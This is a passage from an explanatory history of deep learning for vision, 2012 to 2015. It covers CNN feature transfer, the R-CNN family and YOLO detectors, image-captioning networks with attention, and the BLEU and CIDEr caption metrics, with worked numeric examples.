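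The older systems had not used ImageNet's labels, so these comparisons measure the value of both the extra data and the network. Donahue and colleagues also mention that a network with random weights did about as well on Caltech-101 as traditional features, which suggests some of the benefit came from the layered design alone.

In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) ran a broader test at KTH in Stockholm. They took 4,096 numbers per picture from OverFeat, a publicly available network similar to AlexNet, and trained linear SVMs on those numbers. In a second version, they added cropped, rotated and mirrored copies of each picture and rescaled the numbers.

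| Task | Best method without a network | Network features | With altered copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in PASCAL VOC 2007, without boxes | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| 67 kinds of indoor scene | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| 200 bird species | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |
| 64 object attributes, such as "furry" | 73.7 | 89.0 | 91.5 |

(The scores are mAP in the first row, accuracy in the next three and the area under a related curve in the last.)

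The plain features lost on three of the five tasks, so the altered copies and rescaling mattered a lot. Even the improved version fell short on some searches for other photographs of the same individual object. For example, it scored 68.0 on a collection of Oxford buildings, compared with 81.7 for the best specialised system. This may be because training for classification teaches a network to ignore the differences between two buildings of the same kind. Still, a network trained for one task had come close to or beaten many systems that specialists had tuned for years.

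### R-CNN

Ross Girshick, Jeff Donahue, Trevor Darrell and Jitendra Malik, who had been one of the sceptics, directly addressed the question from the workshop. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) describes their detector, R-CNN, short for "regions with CNN features", where CNN stands for convolutional neural network.

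They decided against sliding the network across the picture as Viola and Jones had done with their classifier. Each response in AlexNet's last convolutional layer draws on an area 195 pixels wide, and neighbouring responses are 32 pixels apart, which made it hard to place a box precisely. R-CNN instead works in five steps:

1. An existing program called selective search proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object of any kind. It starts from small patches of similar pixels and merges neighbouring patches step by step.
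2. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region to 227 by 227 pixels, whatever its shape, and includes a thin border of the surroundings.
3. The network turns each region into 4,096 numbers.
4. One linear SVM per category scores these numbers. If two boxes of the same category overlap too much, R-CNN keeps only the one with the higher score.
5. A linear formula for each category corrects the box.

The correction uses the responses of the fifth layer to predict a shift and a change of size. If a region has its centre at *x* and a width of *w*, the new values are

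$$x' = x + w\,d_x \qquad\qquad w' = w\,e^{d_w}$$

where the formula supplies *d*ₓ and *d*_w. For a region centred at 200 with a width of 100, predictions of 0.1 and 0.2 move the centre to 210 and widen the box to 122 pixels. The vertical position and height work the same way. Because the shift is a fraction of the width, the same prediction suits a dog close to the camera and one far away.

Girshick and colleagues pretrained AlexNet on the contest's 1,000 categories and replaced its last layer with one for the 20 PASCAL VOC categories plus "background". They fine-tuned the network on proposed regions. A region counted as an example of a category if its overlap with a real object was at least 0.5. Such regions were rare, so each batch contained 32 of them and 96 background regions.

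On the 2007 pictures, the best version without fine-tuning had an mAP of 46.2%. Fine-tuning raised this to 54.2%, and adding the box correction raised it to 58.5%. The deformable parts model, the leading detector of 2010, had 33.7%. Fine-tuning helped the features of layers 6 and 7 much more than those of layer 5, which fits the finding that earlier layers are more general.

On the 2010 pictures, R-CNN scored 53.7% and the deformable parts model 33.4%. R-CNN's score includes improvements that the team added in 2014. An older system that also used selective search, but described the regions with hand-designed features, scored 35.1%, so most of R-CNN's gain came from the network and its pretraining, not from the proposed regions. The team also checked whether the pretraining data contained any of the test pictures, and found near-duplicates of only 38 of the 4,952 test pictures from 2007.

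Compared with the deformable parts model, a larger share of R-CNN's mistakes were badly placed boxes, and a smaller share were confusions with the background or another object. One likely reason is that pretraining for classification teaches a network to give the same answer wherever the object is. Better classifiers still improved detection. Replacing AlexNet with the 16-layer VGG network raised the score on the 2007 pictures from 58.5% to 66.0%.

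### Fast R-CNN and Faster R-CNN

R-CNN was slow because it ran the whole network separately for every region. The VGG network needs 15.3 billion multiplications per input, so 2,000 regions took about 31 trillion. Much of this work was repeated, because the regions overlapped and the same filters processed the shared parts of the picture each time. One picture took 47 seconds on a graphics card.

Girshick (2015), in *Fast R-CNN*, removed this repetition by running the convolutional layers once on the whole picture. The program then cuts each region out of the resulting grids, not out of the photograph. The fully connected layers need an input of fixed size, so a special pooling step divides every region into 7 by 7 blocks and keeps the largest response in each. In the VGG network, neighbouring grid positions are 16 pixels apart. A region of 336 by 224 pixels therefore covers 21 by 14 positions,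 and each block covers 3 by 2. (An earlier detector, SPPnet, had also shared the convolutions, but its training method could not update the convolutional layers.)

Fast R-CNN also replaced the separate SVMs and box formulas with two outputs of the same network, which it trains together. The loss for one region is

$$L = -\log p + L_{\text{box}}$$

where *p* is the probability given to the correct category and the second term, which measures the error in the box, applies only if the region contains an object. Training both outputs together gave an mAP of 66.9% on the 2007 pictures, compared with 64.0% when Girshick added the box correction afterwards. Freezing all the convolutional layers reduced the score to 61.4%, but the first four could stay frozen at almost no cost.

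The time per picture fell from 47 seconds to 0.32, and training time fell from 84 hours to 9.5. The 0.32 seconds did not include selective search, which took another 1.5 seconds and was now the slowest part.

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) replaced selective search with a small network that takes the detector's convolutional grids as input. At every grid position, the network considers nine reference boxes, in three sizes and three shapes. For each box, it predicts the probability that the box contains an object of any kind and a correction to the box's position and size. A picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels has about 60 × 40 positions, so it has about 21,600 reference boxes. The program discards boxes that largely duplicate a better one and passes the best 300 to the detector.

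The whole process now took 198 milliseconds. Finding regions took 10 of those, because the convolutions were already done. Part of the speedup came from hardware, since selective search ran on an ordinary processor, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a version for graphics cards would have been faster. But the learned proposals were also better, raising the mAP from 66.9% to 69.9% with the same training pictures.

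### YOLO

Faster R-CNN still worked in two stages, first proposing regions and then classifying them. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, did both in a single pass with a detector called YOLO. It divides the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and the cell that contains the centre of an object is responsible for detecting it. Each cell predicts two boxes and one set of probabilities for the 20 PASCAL VOC categories. A box consists of four numbers for position and size and one for confidence, so the network's output has

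$$7 \times 7 \times (2 \times 5 + 20) = 1{,}470$$

numbers, which describe 98 boxes. To score a box as a dog, the program multiplies its confidence by the cell's probability for "dog". With values of 0.8 and 0.9, the score is 0.72.

YOLO was also pretrained on ImageNet classification. It processed 45 pictures a second, which was fast enough for live video and three times the rate of the Viola–Jones face detector in 2001.

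This speed came with lower accuracy. Each cell can predict only one category and two boxes, so YOLO missed many of the birds in a flock. It also placed boxes less precisely, and an error of a few pixels is enough for a box around a small object to count as a miss. But YOLO mistook background for an object less than half as often as Fast R-CNN. Redmon and colleagues attribute this to YOLO's use of the whole picture, whereas Fast R-CNN classifies one region at a time.

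The table compares the detectors on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test pictures. The first three use the VGG network. The second column of scores shows results when the detectors were also trained on the 2012 pictures.

| Detector | mAP, 2007 training data | mAP, 2007 and 2012 data | Finding regions | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-CNN | 66.0% | – | about 1.5 s | 47 s |
| Fast R-CNN | 66.9% | 70.0% | about 1.5 s | 0.32 s |
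| Faster R-CNN | 69.9% | 73.2% | 0.01 s | 0.19 s |
| YOLO | – | 63.4% | none | 0.02 s |

YOLO and Faster R-CNN ran on different graphics cards, so YOLO's speed advantage is only approximate. With the same training data, YOLO was about ten points less accurate.

### Detection scores in the ImageNet contest

The ImageNet contest added a detection task in 2013, with 200 categories of object, ten times as many as PASCAL VOC. To find pictures with several objects, the organisers searched for scenes, such as "African safari". They had people draw a box around every object in the test pictures that belonged to one of the 200 categories.

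Russakovsky and colleagues report that the best mAP rose from 22.6% in 2013 to 37.2% in 2014 among teams that used only the data provided for the detection task. The GoogLeNet team reached 43.9% in 2014 after pretraining on the contest's classification set, which counted as outside data even though it came from the same contest. That figure is often quoted as if it continued from 22.6%, which makes the score appear to have almost doubled in a year.

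| Year | Detection data only | With pretraining on classification data |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 22.6% | 31.4% (R-CNN, after the contest) |
| 2014 | 37.2% | 43.9% |
| 2015 | – | 62.1% |

The 2015 figure of 62.1% is from He and colleagues, whose Microsoft team won with an ensemble of Faster R-CNN detectors built on ResNet. A single detector reached 58.8%. The organisers had changed the rules to count data from all of the contest's tasks as provided data, so the fair comparison is with 2014's 43.9%, not its 37.2%. That is a gain of 18 points in a year, though the comparison is inexact because the organisers had also replaced some of the test pictures.

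Kaiming He and colleagues measured how much a better classifier improved detection by changing only the network inside Faster R-CNN. Replacing VGG with a 101-layer ResNet raised the mAP from 73.2% to 76.4% on PASCAL VOC 2007, and from 41.5% to 48.4% on COCO, Microsoft's collection of everyday scenes. COCO's main score, which requires more exact boxes because it averages over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, rose from 21.2% to 27.2%. Detection in cluttered scenes was thus still far from solved at the end of 2015.

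### What boxes leave out

A perfect detector would return the same three boxes for the photograph of the dog, the frisbee and the woman whether the woman had just thrown the frisbee or the dog had taken it from her. Redmon and colleagues begin their paper by noting that people who glance at a picture know at once how the objects in it interact, but YOLO's output doesn't include those interactions.

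Razavian and colleagues had shown that a network's features could reveal some of the missing information, such as whether an object was furry or a person wore long sleeves. But each attribute needed its own classifier and its own labelled examples, and there are far more relations than attributes. With 200 categories, there are 200 × 199 = 39,800 ordered pairs of different objects. If just ten verbs could link each pair, a program would need nearly 400,000 classifiers. Most of the combinations, such as a frisbee chasing a dog, hardly ever occur in photographs.

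Language avoids this problem because the same few thousand words can describe all these combinations. A program that wrote its answer one word at a time could learn "catches" from pictures of people with balls and use it for a dog with a frisbee. It would also have to choose what to mention. A detector gets credit for finding the bench in the background, but a person describing the photograph would probably leave it out.

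## 2014 and 2015: networks that write sentences about pictures

Programs had attached sentences to photographs since 2010, but people still supplied most of the wording. Some programs copied sentences written about other pictures, and others put the names of detected objects into fixed sentence patterns.

### Borrowed sentences and templates

Farhadi and colleagues (2010), in *Every Picture Tells a Story*, reduced each picture to a triplet of one object, one action and one scene. For the photograph of a dog leaping for a frisbee while a woman watches, a good triplet would be (dog, jump, park). The program then searched a collection of sentences written by people for ones with a similar triplet. It might return "A dog jumps over a bench in the park", because the triplet can't also include the frisbee or the woman.

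The program in *Baby Talk* (Kulkarni, Premraj and colleagues, 2011) composed new sentences. It used the deformable parts model to find objects in 24 categories, and other classifiers to find sky, road, buildings, trees, water and grass. It scored each region for 21 attributes, such as "brown", "furry" and "wooden", and used hand-written formulas to score each pair of regions for 16 prepositions. The score for "above", for example, was the share of the first region that lay higher than the box around the second.

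Many of these scores were unreliable, so the program combined them with counts of how often phrases such as "brown dog" and "dog on grass" appeared in Flickr descriptions and Google search results. If a classifier scored "feathered" slightly higher than "furry" for a dog, the counts would usually correct the error, since hardly anyone writes "feathered dog".

The program then put the best combination of labels into a template. When the labels were right, the result was accurate but stilted, as in "The first shiny aeroplane is near the second shiny aeroplane." When they were wrong, the sentence stated the mistake as fact, as in "The furry road is in the furry cat." The program had no verbs for actions and no frisbee detector, so its best caption for our photograph would have been something like "The dog is near the person, and by the green grass." Kulkarni and colleagues also tried replacing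 the templates with statistics about neighbouring words, and got ungrammatical output such as "the cow and by the tree".

The survey *Automatic Description Generation from Images* (2016) lists decisions a writer makes besides getting the grammar right, including what to mention, in what order, and when to use a pronoun. Baby Talk simply reported the objects it had detected, one relation at a time.

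Im2Text, which Vicente Ordonez, Girish Kulkarni and Tamara Berg published in 2011, avoided these decisions by copying whole captions. It searched a million captioned Flickr photographs for the ones most similar to the new picture. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) points out that such systems link words to the picture only indirectly, because the program compares only the pictures. The copied captions read naturally but could include details that didn't apply to the new picture. The closest match to our photograph might have the caption "Bella at Grandma's last summer". Some later systems removed such details, and *Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) gives the name of a city as an example.

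Copying also works only if someone has already written a suitable sentence. In *Show and Tell*, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) argue that no stored collection could grow fast enough to keep up with the possible sentences. A program therefore has to compose its own sentences to describe unfamiliar scenes.

### Five captions per picture

To learn this, a network needs many pictures paired with sentences that describe what they show. Captions that people write for their own photographs are plentiful, but they often leave out obvious things, such as the presence of a dog, because the owner's friends can see them. Researchers therefore paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to describe pictures.

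| Collection | Pictures | Sentences for each |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL sentences | 1,000 | up to 5 |
| Flickr8K | 8,000 | 5 |
| Flickr30K | 31,000 | 5 |
| COCO, training and validation | 123,000 | 5 |
| SBU (used by Im2Text) | 1 million | 1, by the owner |

In 2014, Lin and colleagues published COCO, a collection of pictures of everyday scenes. It was by far the largest collection with descriptions that people were paid to write. The researchers had built it for object detection, and workers had outlined the objects in each picture. The pictures available for training and validation also had five captions each, more than 600,000 in total.

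Five people describing the same picture rarely write the same thing. One might write "A dog jumps to catch a frisbee" and another "A woman plays with her dog in a park". A network trained on both learns that a picture has several acceptable descriptions. According to *Seeing More Clearly* in Communications of the ACM, Microsoft's researchers also saw an advantage in captions showing what people consider worth mentioning. If a caption contains the word "horse", the horse is probably prominent in the picture.

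Many words and phrases were rare in the training captions. Karpathy and Li (2014), in *Deep Visual-Semantic Alignments for Generating Image Descriptions*, dropped every word that occurred fewer than five times, which left 8,791 words for COCO and 2,538 for Flickr8K. The phrase "table with wine glasses" occurred only 30 times. There was too little data to learn both vision and language from scratch, so captioning programs started with image networks pretrained on ImageNet.

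### A method from machine translation

The method for captioning pictures came from machine translation. Older translation programs worked in separate steps, such as translating words, matching them up and reordering them. In 2014 several groups replaced all these steps with two recurrent networks.

A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers as its memory. At each step it combines the old memory *h* with the next word *x*:

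$$h_{t+1} = f(h_t, x_t)$$

The function *f* has the same weights at every step, so one network can handle sentences of any length. The first network, the encoder, reads "le chien attrape le frisbee". Its memory after the last word is a fixed-length summary of the sentence. The second network, the decoder, starts with this summary and produces "the dog catches the frisbee", one word at a time. Training adjusts the weights of both networks to make the correct translation more probable.

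The decoder starts from a list of numbers, which does not have to come from a sentence. A convolutional network also condenses its input into a fixed-length list just before its last layer. Four researchers at Google removed the last layer of an image network and used the rest in place of the encoder, so that the program in effect translates a photograph into English, as they explain in the company's announcement, *A picture is worth a thousand (coherent) words* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2014).

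### Show and Tell: one word at a time

Google's captioning program, which the *Show and Tell* paper describes in full, gives every possible sentence *S* a probability for a picture *I*. It builds this up from the probability of each word, given the picture and the words before it:

$$\log p(S \mid I) = \sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p(S_t \mid I, S_0, \ldots, S_{t-1})$$

*S*₀ is a marker for the start of the sentence, and the last item, *S*_N, is a marker for its end. Suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.4 as the first word, "catches" 0.7 after "dog", and "frisbee" 0.9 after "dog catches". If it is then certain that the sentence ends, "dog catches frisbee" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.252. With natural logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

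$$-0.92 - 0.36 - 0.11 \approx -1.38$$

The probability of "catches" depends on "dog" as well as on the picture. After "woman", the same network might give "throws" a higher probability than "catches" for the same picture.

An ordinary recurrent network has trouble learning links between distant words. A 12-word sentence acts like a network of 12 layers, so the error signal can fade as it passes back through them, as it does in deep image networks. Google used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design that Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997 to solve this problem.

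An LSTM stores information in memory cells *c*, and gates control what happens to them. A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current word *x* and its own previous output *m*:

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_{ix}x_t + W_{im}m_{t-1}) \\
f_t &= \sigma(W_{fx}x_t + W_{fm}m_{t-1}) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_{ox}x_t + W_{om}m_{t-1}) \\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tanh(W_{cx}x_t + W_{cm}m_{t-1}) \\
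m_t &= o_t \odot c_t
\end{aligned}
$$

Each *W* is a table of learned weights. The function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item. The forget gate *f* sets how much of the cell's old value to keep, the input gate *i* sets how much new information to add, and the output gate *o* sets how much of the result to pass on.

Suppose a cell holds 0.8, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the new information is 0.4. The cell's new value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.92. If the output gate is also 0.5, the output is 0.46. The network uses all the outputs *m* to compute a score for every word in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

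The old cell value reaches the new one through a single multiplication by the forget gate. If the gate stays at 0.95, more than half of the error signal survives 12 steps along this route. ResNet's shortcuts later gave very deep image networks a similar direct route.

Google's LSTM had 512 cells, and each word entered it as a list of 512 learned numbers. The eight tables of weights in the equations therefore had 8 × 512² ≈ 2.1 million weights, far fewer than AlexNet's 61 million. Words that occurred in similar captions ended up with similar lists. The nearest neighbours of "horse" were "pony", "donkey", "pig", "goat" and "mule", so what the network learned from captions about horses could help it with donkeys, which appeared less often.

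The image network's output also becomes a list of 512 numbers, which the LSTM receives once, before the start marker, as if it were a word. Vinyals and colleagues tried supplying it again at every step, but the results were worse. They concluded that the LSTM was then using noise in the picture to memorise the training captions. The drawback of supplying the picture only once is that the LSTM must keep everything it needs from it in memory until the end of the sentence.

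**Training.** For each training picture, the program runs through a human caption. At every step, the LSTM receives the correct previous word, whatever it would have predicted itself, and assigns a probability to the next one. The loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_t(S_t)$$

The loss for "dog catches frisbee" in the example is 1.38. If gradient descent raises the probability of "catches" from 0.7 to 0.8, the loss falls to 1.24.

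Vinyals and colleagues left the pretrained image network unchanged, apart from its new top layer, because adjusting it on the captions made the results worse. The announcement, however, described training the whole system directly on pictures and captions. Overfitting was the main difficulty, as the carefully captioned collections had fewer than 100,000 training pictures. Dropout and ensembles helped a little, but starting with word lists learned from a large collection of news made no significant difference.

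**Beam search.** The trained network assigns probabilities, but the program still has to find a probable sentence. With a vocabulary of 9,000 words, there are about 700 billion possible sequences of three words. Always choosing the most probable next word is fast, but a good first word can lead to a poor sentence. Beam search keeps several unfinished sentences at each step. Here is an example with a beam of two:

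| Step | Best candidates | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | woman 0.5; dog 0.4; frisbee 0.1 | woman; dog |
| 2 | dog catches 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28; woman throws 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20; woman watches 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | dog catches; woman throws |
| 3 | dog catches frisbee 0.28 × 0.9 = 0.252; woman throws frisbee 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12 | dog catches frisbee |

If the program had chosen the most probable word each time, it would have started with "woman" and ended with "woman throws frisbee", which is less than half as probable. Beam search can still miss the best sentence. If the best sentence had started with "frisbee", the program would have discarded it in the first step. Google used a beam of 20.

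### Matching phrases to regions

Google's program produced one sentence for the whole picture. Fei-Fei Li and Andrej Karpathy, the Stanford student who had written the sceptical essay in 2012, also wanted descriptions of individual regions. Human captions mention the dog and the frisbee but do not give their positions, so Karpathy and Li first trained a network to infer which words belong to which region.

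They used R-CNN to select the 19 most confident boxes in each picture, and added the whole picture as a twentieth. Their program converts each region into a vector *v*. A recurrent network that reads the caption in both directions converts each word into a vector *s* of the same length, so a word's vector also reflects its neighbours. The match between a word and a region is their dot product, which multiplies the two vectors item by item and adds up the results. For each word, only the best region counts:

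$$\text{score} = \sum_{\text{words}} \; \max_{\text{regions}} \; v \cdot s$$

Suppose the matches are as follows:

| | dog region | frisbee region | woman region | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "dog" | 3 | 0 | −1 | 3 |
| "catches" | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 |
| "frisbee" | 0 | 2 | −1 | 2 |

The caption scores 6.5 for this picture. Training requires a picture's own caption to score at least 1 more than other captions do for that picture, and at least 1 more than the same caption does for other pictures. A caption about a kitchen that scored 6 for this picture would add 6 − 6.5 + 1 = 0.5 to the loss. The network never receives the frisbee's position, but captions with "frisbee" often accompany pictures that contain a flat round object, so matching the word to the object is an effective way to reduce the loss.

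Words that distinguish pictures well, such as "kayaking" and "pumpkins", ended up with long vectors and a large influence on the score, while words such as "simply" and "actually" had vectors close to zero.

Choosing the best region separately for each word can split a phrase across regions. In "brown dog", the word "brown" might score 1.2 for a tree trunk and 0.8 for the dog, while "dog" scores 3 for the dog. Karpathy and Li therefore add a bonus whenever neighbouring words share a region. With a bonus of 1, assigning both words to the dog gives 0.8 + 3 + 1 = 4.8, more than the 1.2 + 3 = 4.2 for splitting them. *Deep Fragment Embeddings for Bidirectional Image Sentence Mapping*, an earlier version of this method that Karpathy, Li and Armand Joulin published in June 2014, needed a separate program to parse each sentence's grammar, but the new version did not.

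The matched phrases and regions became training data for a second network, which wrote the descriptions. This simple recurrent network had no gates and received the region's features only at the first word. Trained on whole pictures, the same design wrote ordinary captions. One was "man in black shirt is playing a guitar", which did not occur in the training data. "Man in black shirt" occurred 20 times and "is playing guitar" 60 times, so the network had probably combined the two.

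The same reliance on familiar phrases can produce errors. Communications of the ACM shows a photograph of a baby with a toothbrush, which the Stanford program captioned as a young boy holding a baseball bat. A simplified calculation shows how this might happen. Suppose the pixels favour "toothbrush" over "baseball bat" by two to one, but after "a young boy is holding a", captions continue with "baseball bat" ten times as often as with "toothbrush". Multiplied together, the two ratios favour the bat by five to one.

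Karpathy and Li acknowledged that their approach needed two separately trained models. The model that generated the text also received only one region of the image at a time, at a fixed resolution, so it could not, for example, switch between a dog and a woman to determine what was happening between them.

### Detected words and a separate language model

Microsoft's program handled vision and writing separately. Xiaodong He, one of its developers, described three steps to Communications of the ACM. The program first listed the words that probably applied to the picture, then wrote as many as 500 candidate sentences from them, and finally ranked the sentences by how well each fit the picture as a whole.

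The word detectors learned from captions without boxes. If a caption contains "frisbee", training assumes that at least one region shows it. Suppose three regions have probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 of showing a frisbee. The probability that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

Training raises this number for pictures with "frisbee" in the caption and lowers it for the others. The method works for verbs and adjectives too. "Riding", for instance, tends to go with a person on top of a horse.

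A language model trained on the captions then arranged the detected words into sentences. It had learned which words tend to follow others, for example that people in captions sit on chairs much more often than they stand on them, so it could correct some detection errors. To rank the sentences, the program converted each one and the picture into vectors and compared them, which favoured sentences that fit the whole scene rather than just a few of its parts.

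Vinyals and colleagues objected to earlier systems that joined separate solutions, and preferred a single model with a single goal. But a chain of steps can make errors easier to trace. If Microsoft's program mentioned a cat that was not in the picture, its developers could check whether "cat" had been on the list of detected words. Google's program had no such list to check, because the corresponding information was spread over 512 numbers.

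### Attention: returning to the picture for each word

Xu and colleagues, in Montreal and Toronto, had the writing network use the picture again before every word. They took the picture's features from one of VGG's convolutional layers, which still preserves where things are, rather than from its fully connected layers. The layer's output is a 14 by 14 grid with 512 numbers at each position, so the picture becomes 196 vectors, *a*₁ to *a*₁₉₆.

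Before word *t*, a small network compares the LSTM's previous state with each of these vectors and produces a relevance score *e*. Softmax turns the scores into weights *α* that add up to 1, and the LSTM receives the weighted sum *z*:

$$z_t = \sum_{i=1}^{196} \alpha_{ti}\, a_i$$

With three positions, showing the dog, the frisbee and the grass, the scores after "dog catches" might be 1, 3 and 0. The weights would then be 0.11, 0.84 and 0.04. If a feature that responds to round objects has the values 2, 10 and 0 at these positions, the LSTM receives their weighted average, 8.7. A plain average would be 4. The weights can be completely different for the next word.

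This version, called soft attention, can be trained with ordinary backpropagation. Xu and colleagues also built a hard version, which picks one position at random, using the weights as probabilities. Backpropagation cannot calculate a slope through a random choice, so the hard version learns by trial and error. Training makes a choice more likely if the network then gives the correct caption a higher probability than the recent average. Xu and colleagues trained the soft version to keep each position's total weight over the whole caption close to 1, so that the network would not ignore parts of the picture.

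With attention, the LSTM no longer had to remember the whole picture, which had been the main drawback of Google's design. Unlike Karpathy and Li's approach, attention didn't need an object detector, so it could focus on things that no detector had a category for, such as a stretch of water. *Show and Tell* had found that supplying the picture at every step led to overfitting. Attention also uses the picture at every step, but it may have avoided this problem because its selection changes with each word, while Google had repeated the same summary.

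The weights can also be displayed as bright patches on the photograph. The soft version captioned one picture "A woman holding a clock in her hand", while the hard version described a donut. A map of the weights helps to show whether the network used the wrong part of the picture or misnamed the right part. The maps are coarse because neighbouring positions draw on heavily overlapping areas. They show which features entered the calculation, but not what the LSTM did with them.

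### The announcements of November 2014

In October 2014, Junhua Mao and colleagues at Baidu and the University of California, Los Angeles, released a paper on captioning images with a recurrent network. Five more teams released papers in November. Karpathy and Li's paper followed in early December, and an earlier version of it had already appeared as a Stanford technical report.

| Team | How the picture enters | What writes the sentence |
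|---|---|---|
| Baidu and UCLA | at every word | simple recurrent network |
| Toronto | through vectors shared by pictures and sentences | neural language model |
| Berkeley | at every word | two-layer LSTM |
| Google | once, before the first word | LSTM |
| Microsoft | as a list of detected words | separate language model |
| Carnegie Mellon and Microsoft | through features that the network also tries to reconstruct from the words | recurrent network |
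| Stanford | once, with the first word | simple recurrent network |

Kiros, Salakhutdinov and Zemel (2014) introduced the Toronto design in *Unifying Visual-Semantic Embeddings with Multimodal Neural Language Models*. They trained a network to give matching pictures and sentences similar vectors, and found that they could then combine picture and word vectors by adding and subtracting them. For example, when they took the vector for a picture of a blue car, subtracted the one for "blue" and added the one for "red", the result was close to the vectors for pictures of red cars.

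Most of the public heard about only two of these systems, Google's and Stanford's. Google announced its program on 17 November and said the result was "a bit closer" to what people do easily. One of its example captions was "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top oven". The New York Times reported on both systems that day. Business Standard also ran the article, under the headline *A software that reads images as humans do*, which claimed much more than Google's announcement had. The article mentioned future help for blind people and robots, but also surveillance cameras that might recognise certain kinds of behaviour and alert the authorities.

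Stanford published its own report the next day, in which Li told Abate (2014) that the program was "an important milestone" and the first that "could tell a basic story about an unknown image" by identifying objects and putting them in context. Abate gave "dog lies on rug" and "boy stands near cow" as examples of what such a program might write. The claim to be first is doubtful. Baby Talk had named objects in new pictures and related them to each other in 2011, and several of the other teams had already released their papers when Stanford's report appeared. The 2014 programs were new because they learned to compose sentences, including the verbs, from examples.

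### Why so many teams arrived at once

The parts needed for captioning networks became available within about two years. AlexNet showed in 2012 that a convolutional network could recognise objects in ordinary photographs, and DeCAF showed in 2013 that its features were useful for other tasks. COCO supplied the captions in 2014, and the papers on translation with pairs of recurrent networks came out that summer and autumn. After that, replacing the encoder in those translation systems with an image network was a fairly obvious step for anyone who knew both fields.

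Several people did know both, because they had helped to develop the parts. Oriol Vinyals co-wrote DeCAF and also co-wrote one of the translation papers with Ilya Sutskever of the AlexNet team. Jeff Donahue, who led the work on DeCAF, also led Berkeley's captioning project. Two of COCO's creators, Piotr Dollár and Lawrence Zitnick, worked on Microsoft's program. Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal had worked on the translation networks before joining Xu's project on attention. The teams may have worked separately, but they had read the same papers.

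This explains why the papers appeared in 2014 better than it explains why they clustered in November. The clustering was probably due to the submission deadline for the field's main conference. Submissions for the 2015 meeting in Boston closed in mid-November, and both Google's and Microsoft's papers appeared there. Teams that had started at different times in 2014 therefore had the same deadline, and a reason to publish quickly once they saw the others' results.

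Researchers didn't need much equipment either. Xu and colleagues trained their soft attention model on COCO in less than three days on one graphics card, using a pretrained VGG network that Oxford had made public. They and the Stanford team released their code. Google later released an open-source program with *Show and Tell* (Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues, 2016), a longer version of its earlier paper.

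## How good the captions of 2015 were

The teams chose the example captions in the announcements of November 2014. FastML's *What you wanted to know about AI*, a blog post written soon afterwards, pointed out that every caption on the front page of Stanford's project was correct, while many in the larger demonstration behind it were wrong, such as "A bunch of bananas are hanging from a ceiling". Toronto's program had written "a young boy has a baby in his mouth" about another photograph. FastML concluded that these programs did not understand numbers, colours or the meaning of words. But FastML had picked its examples for their mistakes, so we need a score over many pictures to know how often the programs failed.

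### BLEU and CIDEr

Paying people to rate captions is slow and expensive, so researchers mostly relied on automatic scores. The most common was BLEU, which came from machine translation. It measures how many of a caption's words and short word sequences also occur in human captions for the same picture.

A program might write "a dog catches a frisbee on the beach" for a photo that two people described as "a brown dog catches a frisbee in a park" and "a woman watches her dog jump on the grass".

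| Length of sequence | In the program's caption | Also in a human caption | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 8 | 7 (all but "beach") | 0.875 |
| 2 words | 7 | 4 ("dog catches", "catches a", "a frisbee", "on the") | 0.571 |
| 3 words | 6 | 2 ("dog catches a", "catches a frisbee") | 0.333 |
| 4 words | 5 | 1 ("dog catches a frisbee") | 0.200 |

A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in a single human caption, so a program gains little by writing "a a a a". BLEU-4 combines the four shares *p* and multiplies the result by a penalty *b* for short captions:

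$$\text{BLEU-4} = b\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4} = 0.88 \times 0.43 \approx 0.38$$

The penalty is $e^{1-9/8} = 0.88$, because the program's caption has eight words and the human captions have nine. Researchers usually multiply the score by 100, which gives 38.

This is a high score for a caption that puts the dog on a beach. Changing "beach" to "grass" would raise it only to 46. "A puppy leaps after a flying disc" would be accurate but score zero, because it shares no two-word sequence with either human caption. In practice, the program adds up the counts over the whole test set before calculating the shares, so one such caption lowers the overall score only slightly. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015) acknowledges that BLEU works poorly for comparing individual sentences.

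Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014), in *CIDEr*, proposed a score designed for captions. They had noticed that the caption people like best is often not the one closest to what people typically write, and they set out to measure closeness. CIDEr gives each word sequence a weight that depends on how rare it is:

$$\text{weight} = \log \frac{\text{number of pictures}}{\text{number of pictures with the sequence in a human caption}}$$

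If there are 1,000 pictures and "a" occurs in the captions of all of them, its weight is log 1 = 0. If "dog" occurs for 50 pictures and "frisbee" for 18, their weights are about 3 and 4. CIDEr treats each caption as a vector of these weights and calculates how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Counting only these two words, a human caption that mentions both has the vector (3, 4), whose length is 5. A program that mentions only the dog has the vector (3, 0) and gets

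$$\frac{3 \times 3 + 4 \times 0}{5 \times 3} = 0.6$$

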